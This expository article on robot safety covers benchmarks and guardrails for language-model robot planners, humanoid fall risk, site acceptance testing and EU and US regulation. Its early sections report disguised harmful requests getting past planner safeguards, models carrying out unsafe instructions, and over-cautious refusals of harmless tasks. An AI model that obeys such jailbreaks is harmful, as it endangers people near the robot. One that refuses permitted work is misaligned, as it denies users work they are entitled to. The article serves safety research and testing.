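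Amending the rules had mixed results. Five rounds raised the average score of one set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds made Asimov's laws worse. The 84.3% figure is probably a little too high, because it is the best of 339 results on the same questions.

A bigger problem is that the score doesn't separate the two kinds of error. A model that refuses many harmless tasks can score the same as one that accepts many harmful ones. In a live demonstration, a model with a constitution correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. But it also objected to cutting a banana, which it considered fragile, and so a sensible rule protecting fragile things caused a false stop. Sermanet and colleagues accept that no constitution can cover every case and that a model needs common sense to interpret one.

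### Later versions of the benchmark

A model may recognise a dangerous scene and still not know what its own robot can safely do. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 pictures with physical limits attached. In a typical example, the robot could not lift anything over 20 kg, and the model had to point to the objects the robot was allowed to pick up.

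The three leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. The best models correctly judged whether a proposed action would make an injury more or less likely only 74% of the time. On the pictures, the models broke the limit stated in the prompt in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Newer models have since replaced these, and Jindal and colleagues found that training on examples of reasoning about such limits reduced the errors. Still, a factory controller can enforce a 20 kg limit with a load sensor, which measures an object's weight instead of estimating it from appearance.

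*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a third version, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a planner refuses tasks that break its operating limits, avoids giving the action model jobs it can't do, and asks a person for help when an order or scene is unclear. It also tests whether the planner triggers a protective stop when hardware fails or somebody comes too close. This is closer to what a robot cell needs, because the model has to act in time as well as give the right answer.

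### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that sits between the planner and the robot and turns general rules into a formal specification for the robot's current scene. It starts with a few rules in plain language, a list of the actions the robot can perform, and a map of places and objects that the robot updates as it moves.

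Suppose that a mobile robot works beside the box-stacking cell and that its map shows a worker standing at the pallet. A language model inside RoboGuard applies the rule against harming people to this map and writes

G ¬goto(pallet)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and G means "at every step", so under this formula the robot must never go to the pallet. The formula is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, then checks each step the planner proposes. If the steps satisfy the formula, the robot carries them out. If one of them is goto(pallet), the program replaces the plan with one that satisfies the formula. The model that writes the formula never receives the user's request, so a misleading request can't influence it directly.

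Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a wheeled robot and in simulation, with 70 harmful requests in three kinds of surroundings. When they disguised the requests to get past the planner's own safeguards, the unprotected robot accepted 92.3% of them. With RoboGuard, it accepted 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacking program also had access to RoboGuard's internal state. RoboGuard allowed all the safe tasks.

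The evidence on safe tasks is weaker than the evidence on harmful ones. The only ten safe tasks involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. A system that wrongly refused a quarter of such tasks would still allow all ten about 6% of the time. None of the ten seems to have required the robot to do something useful right beside a person, where over-caution is most likely.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the robot's final plan will always satisfy the formula. The proof can't show that the formula is the right one, and the failures occurred when it was wrong. Some harmful requests got through because the model did not recognise that an everyday tool could also be a weapon. When the model did not write out its reasoning step by step, the share of harmful requests that got through in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

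RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one trial, it set no limits about people until the robot found a person, and then it added one that prevented a collision. But a worker hidden behind a stack of boxes is not on the map, so RoboGuard sets no limit to protect that worker.

### Accepting harmful tasks and refusing harmless ones

Language models solve part of the specification problem. A designer no longer has to predict that a worker will stand at the pallet, because the model can apply a general rule when it happens. But the model produces the exact, checkable condition only while the robot is working, so no engineer can review it beforehand. The model may also interpret the rule too loosely or too strictly.

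Recent tests have found many cases of loose interpretation. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models control of a pair of real robot arms and issued four unsafe instructions, 20 times each. Four of the models usually refused to damage a human-shaped object. None refused any of the other three instructions more than once in 20 attempts, although these could have started a fire or otherwise endangered people in the room. The models seem to have recognised danger when the target looked like a person, but not when the harm would be indirect. In *Refusals That Bend*, Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) tested a planner with a written constitution. It refused 846 of 1,121 unsafe tasks, but in about a fifth of those cases it no longer refused after ordinary changes to the scene.

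Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *LEASH*. They had models control robot arms in 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a real robot, then added three checks. These review the instruction, each proposed action, and any step that can't be undone, such as opening the gripper. A small, fast model scores the safety of each from 0 to 1, and the robot may go ahead only if the score is above a threshold. The table gives the results on the real robot, out of 13 tasks.

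| Planner | Harmful, without checks | Harmful, with checks | Safe and successful, without checks | Safe and successful, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

"Harmful" includes damage to property and near misses, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand, so these are not injury rates. A result also counts as successful if the robot rightly refused a task.

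The checks reduced harm and increased success at the same time. Moving a threshold can't normally do both, so the checks acted more like a better sensor. But the four best planners all failed the same two tasks, moving a blade around a person's hand and handing somebody a small knife. They often never started, or moved the knife well away from the person and did not finish. Two of these planners had rarely declined in similar simulated scenes, so a designer who tested them only in simulation would not have discovered that they were too cautious around real people.

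A commercial robot-control service, tested separately on 13 of the simulated tasks, was even more cautious. It caused no harm in 39 runs but completed the task safely in only 28.2% of them.

None of this comes near the reliability that factories expect of a safety function. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours on average. With the checks, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in 276 simulated runs, but at roughly four minutes each, those runs total only about 19 hours.

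### A safety layer that does not depend on the model

In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) argues that a robot should not rely on a chatbot's reasoning to decide whether it can safely swing a heavy arm near someone's face. Barez wants safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that the arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. The gate switch on a fenced robot cell already works this way, stopping the arm even if somebody tricks the planner into ordering a dangerous movement.

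But a layer like this can't recognise dangers that depend on what an object is or where it ends up. In Barez's example, a robot tilts a kettle in the same way whether the water goes into a mug or onto a child's hand. A rule that kept the arm away from people would prevent some scalds, but it would also prevent the robot from handing anyone a cup of tea.

A group that includes Hamed Hassani, Alexander Robey and Barez puts more weight on judging context. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports that they want clearer written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data about which actions are safe. Hassani says safety "can't rest on a single guardrail at the end". Since Barez co-wrote that paper, the two positions are better understood as parts of one design than as rivals.

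I think the physical layer has to come first wherever a robot is strong enough to kill. A model-based check can then deal with hot water, sharp tools and foolish orders. It may add restrictions, but it should not be able to switch off a zone or raise a speed limit that the physical layer enforces. The two layers also need separate sensors, because if they share a camera, neither will detect a worker the camera misses.

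*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends much the same division. While the robot runs, its software should check each action against physical limits, the distance to people and the user's authority to give the order. The robot should also have an independent emergency stop. This works for an arm bolted to the floor, because it is usually safe once it has stopped.

### When stopping is dangerous

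A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it may fall if its power is cut. A protective stop that removes power could therefore drop the robot on the person whose approach triggered it. Carmakers including BMW and Mercedes-Benz have tried humanoids in their factories, where people work nearby.

A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. Treat the robot as a rigid pole with mass m = 70 kg and height h = 1.7 m. When it topples, it releases

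energy = ½mgh ≈ 583 joules

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². That is about 2.6 times the energy of the box-stacking arm at full speed. The top of the pole reaches the floor at √(3gh), or about 7 m/s.

If the pole starts out leaning 5 degrees, it takes about 1.2 s to fall. Somebody walking towards it covers 2.0 m in that time. To ensure it lands on nobody, the robot may lose power only if nobody is within 1.7 + 2.0 = 3.7 m, a circle of 43 m². A real robot with limp joints would probably crumple and land closer to its feet, although an outstretched arm could reach further.

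This also changes the choice between cautious and permissive settings. In the earlier sensor example, a false stop lost a minute of work, which could justify an extremely cautious threshold of −2.2. If each false stop now risks a fall and is therefore a thousand times as bad, the formula for the best threshold adds ⅓ ln(1,000), or 2.3, which raises it to about 0.1. The sensor then misses about one person in 500, instead of one in ten million. Stopping when in doubt is no longer the cautious rule, because stopping can also hurt someone.

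ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. In 2025 it was still at an early drafting stage, so builders had no finished requirements to follow.

One way to make a stop safer is to have the robot stop working but keep its motors powered so that it can balance while standing still. This avoids a fall, but the balancing system then has to be as reliable as a safety function, because people depend on it whenever they are close to the robot. A fixed arm doesn't need a balancing system because its brakes can hold it without power.

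The robot can also kneel or sit down before the power goes off. If that takes 2 s, a person can walk 3.2 m in that time, so the robot has to start early. A humanoid's controller could work like SARA shield, the controller that stores a verified braking manoeuvre before each small movement. It could allow a step only after checking that the robot could reach a stable posture after that step without hitting anyone. This check would be harder than for an arm because it would also depend on the floor, the load and the grip of the feet.

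SiliconANGLE reports that the Gemini Robotics 2 action model can adjust a humanoid's centre of gravity to reduce the risk of falling. That should help in ordinary work, but the adjustment relies on a learned model, so Barez's argument for an independent layer applies to balance as much as to reaching.

None of these methods works if the battery or a leg joint fails suddenly. Protection then has to come from the robot's build or the layout of the floor. A wide wheeled base can keep the robot upright without power, but it can't climb stairs or cross rough ground. A 30 kg robot 1.2 m tall would release about 176 joules in a fall, less than a third as much as the larger robot. A fence set back further than the robot can fall protects everyone outside it, but the humanoid then has to work away from people, like the robot arms it was meant to improve on.

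## Testing a rule set and deciding whether to accept it

Before a robot cell goes into service, somebody has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. The integrator normally tests the finished cell on the factory floor, and the employer checks the results. OSHA calls this site acceptance testing. Testing on site matters because a cell that worked in the integrator's workshop may behave differently with the factory's power supply, lighting and neighbouring machines.

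An assessor might go through the box-stacking cell in this order:

| Step | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review the risk assessment | A danger with no safeguard, or a safeguard with too low a grade | A danger nobody has imagined |
| Measure stopping time and distance | Weak brakes, a slow controller | Wear that happens later |
| Move test pieces through the fields | A gap, a field in the wrong place, a scanner out of line | People outside the scanning plane or unlike the test piece |
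| Create faults on purpose | A broken wire or stuck relay that the controller doesn't detect | Combinations of faults, mistakes in the design itself |
| Try to restart with a dummy inside | Places where a restart could catch somebody | Places nobody tries |
| Log stops in operation | Dirty sensors, altered settings, bypassing | Missed detections, which cause no stop |

### Reviewing the risk assessment

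The assessor starts with the risk assessment, which lists the jobs people do at the cell, the dangers of each job and the measures against them. It comes first because the later tests mostly check written requirements. *From risks to requirements* (Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues, 2015) cites evidence that 40% of the faults behind incidents with programmable control systems arose while engineers were specifying the safety requirements.

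The document also has to describe this particular cell. OSHA recommends a separate assessment even for identical robots in the same plant, since one may stand beside a wall and the other beside a walkway.

Next the assessor checks the performance level that each safety function needs. Under ISO 13849-1, which defines these levels, the required level depends on three judgements: how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way.

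| Possible injury | Avoidable, rare exposure | Avoidable, frequent exposure | Hard to avoid, rare exposure | Hard to avoid, frequent exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | a | b | b | c |
| Irreversible | c | d | d | e |

Later editions also let the assessor lower the required level by one if the dangerous event is improbable. The box-stacking arm can kill, and people approach it ten times an hour, so its stopping function needs level d if they could usually dodge the arm and level e if they couldn't. The assessor's judgement about dodging therefore changes the permitted rate of dangerous failures by a factor of ten.

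### How far assessors agree

Malm and colleagues sent descriptions of nine hazards in one robot cell to 17 people from industry and research institutes. Two risk assessment specialists prepared reference answers for the seven hazards that called for a safety function. The table shows how many people chose each level.

| Hazard | a | b | c | d | e | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power returns while an operator is inside | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 1 | c |
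| Restart with a technician hidden under a conveyor | 0 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 1 | a |
| Restart after an emergency stop, with no check of the cell | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 | c |
| A 2 kg part falls on an operator inspecting it | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | e |
| The arm hits an operator during an inspection | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | d |
| Somebody enters by the wrong route | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | c |
| Somebody falls over the conveyor into the cell | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 3 | d |

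Of these 117 answers, only 32 (27%) matched the specialists', while 57 were stricter and 28 were more lenient. For the falling part, the answers covered all five levels, and level a permits dangerous failures about a thousand times as often as level e.

The specialists gave the hidden technician the lowest level because written instructions required anyone entering to put a padlock on the door. Malm and colleagues think the others overlooked this requirement. But workers often skip the padlock, so the others' stricter answers seem easier to defend.

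The 17 worked from written descriptions, usually without standards or accident data, and spent little time on each case. A team standing in front of the cell would probably agree more. Clear writing also seems to help. Across the nine cases, the readability of a description correlated at 0.69 with the number of people who matched the specialists, and in a parallel test on mobile machinery the correlation was 0.90.

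A hazard's grade also depends on the standard used. Everyone in both tests graded each hazard twice, once under ISO 13849-1 and once under another machinery standard, IEC 62061. The two grades were equivalent in only 152 of 299 cases.

An ISO technical report says that risk assessments "are not scientific exercises" and that it is better to spend effort reducing risk than perfecting the ratings. Malm and colleagues reply that a wrong rating can lead to a dangerous or needlessly expensive machine. Both points are fair. An assessor can ask for the reasons behind each of the three judgements. If people still disagree, installing a fixed panel may resolve the dispute because it has no control system to grade.

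### Trying the safeguards

The assessor then measures how long the arm takes to stop with its heaviest load, at full speed and full reach. If the arm takes longer than the designer assumed, the field is too small. Just walking into the field and watching the arm stop would not reveal this.

The measured stopping time also goes out of date. Pilz (2017) points out that a machine may stay in service for 30 years or more, during which its parts can wear and someone can raise its speed. Britain's official guide to light curtains, HSE's *Application of electro-sensitive protective equipment using light curtains and light beam devices* (1999), therefore covers repeated inspections as well as the first. *Lighting’s vital role in safe HMI*, a trade article in Process Engineering, says that everyday function checks are "no substitute" for this periodic testing, which includes the stopping time. A controller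 can also time every stop itself, but IEC treats this function as optional.

To test the light curtain, the assessor takes a rod as thick as the smallest object the curtain must detect and passes it through at several heights. For the scanner, the assessor moves a cylinder about as wide as a leg around the whole edge of the field. The manufacturer has already tested the device itself, and the contents list of IEC's main standard for such sensors includes humidity, electrical disturbance and stray light. The on-site test checks that the device guards the right place. Bajrami and colleagues note that acceptance testing must validate every configuration, so if the robot switches between four protective fields, the assessor has to test all four. The assessor must also check that the controller selects the right one. Holding a pole out over the scanning plane will show how far somebody can lean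 in before the arm stops.

The assessor next introduces faults deliberately. This could mean unplugging the scanner, joining two wires that should be separate or holding a relay closed. The arm should stop, or at least not start again. The time the system takes to detect the fault also matters. Leuze explains that Type 2 safety sensors, the simplest class, check themselves periodically and can lose their protective function between checks. If a sensor checked itself once an hour, for example, a fault would go undetected for half an hour on average, long enough for five people to approach the box-stacking arm unprotected.

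Nobody can try every combination of faults. If the safety circuit has 100 parts and each can fail in three ways, there are 300 single faults, which take 25 hours to test at five minutes each. The 44,550 pairs of faults in different parts would take five months of testing day and night.

The hazards in Malm and colleagues' robot cell are a good basis for restart trials. The assessor can put a dummy under the conveyor, then shut the gate and press reset, cut and restore the power, or release the emergency stop. In their cell, a pallet muted the light curtain by breaking two crossed beams at once, and the designers expected a falling person to break only one beam or to reach the curtain first. An assessor could check this by dropping the dummy onto the conveyor at several angles.

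When everything has passed, OSHA suggests recording a checksum of the safety settings, a short code calculated from all of them. If somebody later trims the scanner's field by a few centimetres, the code changes. The checksum can't show that the original settings were right, and it stays the same if a forklift knocks the scanner round on its bracket.

### What a run of passes can prove

Suppose that the sensor misses a share p of people. The chance that it detects N people in a row is

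(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

If each trial has a chance p of a miss and pN is 3, the chance of seeing no misses in N trials is about 5%. So if N trials pass without a miss, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N.

| Trials without a miss | Miss rate is below | Time at ten approaches an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12.5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 months |
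| 30 million | 0.00001%, or 10⁻⁷ | 340 years |

The last row uses the target from the earlier threshold example, one missed person in ten million. The 340 years are years of continuous running. If the sensor misses one person during the test, the engineer needs about 47 million trials instead of 30 million.

A thousand identical cells would record 30 million approaches in about four months, but an approach counts as a trial only if somebody checks whether the sensor detected the person. A machine that pushed a cylinder into the scanner's field every five seconds could complete 30 million trials in less than five years, but those trials would show only how reliably the scanner detects cylinders.

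The calculation also assumes that the people in the test are like those who will use the cell. If one approach in a thousand involves a crouching worker, a test of 100 ordinary approaches has a 90% chance of including none. Testing crouching people deliberately is more efficient. After 300 crouching approaches without a miss, the miss rate for crouching people is below 1%. Since they make up a thousandth of all approaches, they add at most one miss per 100,000 approaches to the total. Showing that with ordinary approaches would take 300,000 trials. This method works only for postures that somebody has thought to test.

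### What engineers rely on instead

No factory tests a cell for 340 years, so most of the confidence in it has to come from sources other than testing, including physics. Trials add little to what an engineer already knows about a strong fence that stands beyond the arm's reach. Once the engineer has measured the arm's speed, reaction time and braking, they can calculate the separation distance, provided the formula's assumptions hold.

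Redundancy reduces the number of trials needed to demonstrate a low failure rate. If two independent stopping circuits each fail once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million. The engineer can demonstrate each circuit's failure rate with 3,000 trials, while demonstrating one in a million directly would take 3 million. But circuits, like sensors, may share a cause of failure, such as a single power supply. Testing them separately wouldn't reveal this, so somebody has to trace the wiring.

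Engineers analyze component faults with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they list the ways each part can fail and work out what would happen to the cell. According to Hamrikova and colleagues, a new annex to ISO's Part 1 matches that part's requirements with ways of checking them, such as inspection, practical tests and measurement, but FMEA is the only analysis technique it specifies.

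FMEA is less useful when every part works and the cell is still dangerous. Two other methods start from what people and machines do. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) takes each step of a task and asks what would happen if it came late, say, or didn't happen at all. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with a diagram of who or what controls what, including the people, and asks how each command could be unsafe. For the command to stop the arm, the answers might be:

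| How the stop could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when somebody needs it | A worker stands on the conveyor, above the scanning plane |
| It happens when stopping does harm | The arm stops while it is pressing somebody against a post |
| It comes too late | Somebody runs into the field |
| It ends too soon | A worker in the cell cleans a reflector, and the restored beam lets the arm resume |

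No component has failed in any of these examples, so an engineer who listed only broken parts could miss all four. Hamrikova and colleagues cite studies in which STPA helped engineers connect human and technical causes.

STPA doesn't give a failure rate, though, and its users still have to think of the worker on the conveyor. Hamrikova and colleagues propose combining HAZOP and FMEA with a breakdown of the task and a table of risks. Their demonstration on a simulated assembly station shows how the procedure works, but not whether it finds more dangers than a simpler one.

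### False stops before and after acceptance

Almost every acceptance test checks only for missed detections, so a cell that stops for everything will pass. In the threshold example, the sensor set at 0 misses very few people but causes 30 false stops an hour. A test piece would stop the robot every time, and the assessor could approve the cell without learning that workers would bypass the sensor within a week.

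The assessor can avoid this by watching a few shifts of ordinary production before accepting the cell, with a limit on false stops agreed in advance. It is also easiest to move an aisle or change a sensor before acceptance, because companies are reluctant to reopen an accepted safety design.

After that, the cell needs a log of stops. Each entry should include the time, the sensor and field that triggered the stop, the arm's speed and position, how long the robot stood still and who reset it. The most useful item is the cause, which a person usually has to add. It should at least separate people working at the cell from passers-by, as Bajrami and colleagues did, because the remedies differ. The log should allow "unknown" as a cause so that people don't guess.

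Suppose the box-stacking cell averages 20 false stops a shift. If the stops occur independently, the count will usually be within about 4 or 5 of that average. A rise to 35 therefore probably has a cause, such as a dirty scanner screen, a new route for trolleys or a loose sensor. With that many false stops, somebody may also soon bypass the safeguard.

A sudden fall in the number of stops is more worrying. If stops occurred independently, the count would drop to three or fewer by chance in only about one shift in 300,000. Real stops come in clusters, so such a drop is more likely than that, but if the robot has stacked as many pallets as usual, somebody should check the same day whether the scanner's field has shrunk or the scanner has been disconnected. The drop may have a good cause, such as a new guide rail that keeps boxes from falling, but a production chart would look equally good if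 someone had disabled the scanner.

The log can't show missed detections. To find them, an engineer could film the cell for a week and compare the times when somebody was in the field with the recorded stops. Forty hours of film would cover about 400 approaches, and if it showed no misses, the miss rate would be below about 0.75%. Filming would reveal a badly placed scanner, but it couldn't confirm a rate as low as one in ten million.

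### European law in December 2026

Machinery placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 must comply with the Machinery Directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the directive on that date.

The new regulation lets manufacturers assess most machinery themselves, but requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a person detector that stops learning before the manufacturer sells it.

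A learned person detector could also have come under the technical requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, the Act's main technical requirements for high-risk systems will instead apply to machinery through additions to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must write these additions, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should therefore not need separate assessments for the AI component and the machine.

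The Machinery Regulation could therefore apply for up to a year and a half before its detailed AI requirements do, though its general safety requirements apply throughout. Manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act until equivalent machinery standards exist. Where no such standard exists, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base the risk assessment on current technical standards, and to take account of the state of science to avoid liability.

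Whether an AI system performs a safety function under the amended AI Act depends on the purpose its provider states. A system meant only to improve performance or convenience doesn't count. The motor factory's monitor, which stops the robot when somebody comes close, would probably meet the definition, while the Stuttgart camera, which recommends field sizes to an engineer, probably wouldn't. Software that lets the arm run faster when it detects nobody is harder to classify. Its provider could describe it as a way to raise output, although a person it failed to detect would be in more danger.

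### American rules

R15.06-2025 is the American version of ISO 10218:2025. According to Robotics 24/7, American and Canadian experts wrote its third part because ISO's standards don't cover the firms that use robot cells. These firms are responsible for the cell during most of its life, including every later inspection.

R15.06 is voluntary, and OSHA labels such standards "NOT OSHA regulations". Its robotics page still lists the 2012 edition. OSHA has no specific regulation for robots, so it applies general rules, including those on machine guarding and on locking out power. Employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, and *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification* (Mehta, 2025) reports that R15.06 falls under this duty. OSHA's robot manual isn't a rule either, but *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*,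 by the law firm Orr & Reno, says the agency may use the manual as a basis for citing an employer.

Maren Roush, who manages robot standards at the trade association A3, told Mehta that R15.06 can also cover AI-driven robots because it requires a risk assessment. She is right, but 17 people couldn't agree about the risk from a falling 2 kg part, and a robot that chooses its own actions is harder to assess.

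### Guidance on AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called TR 5469, gives more specific advice. It covers AI that is part of a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard a machine controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. In the box-stacking cell, a learned person detector that stops the arm would fall in the first group, and a gate switch that stops an arm directed by a language model in the second. An assessor can test the gate switch in the usual way, whatever the model does. The detector is much harder to accept, because the 3/N limit restricts what testing can show about its miss rate and nobody can list all the ways a trained network might fail.

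The certification company Nemko stresses that TR 5469, a technical report, offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The examples part was still a committee draft in April 2026, when its comment period closed.
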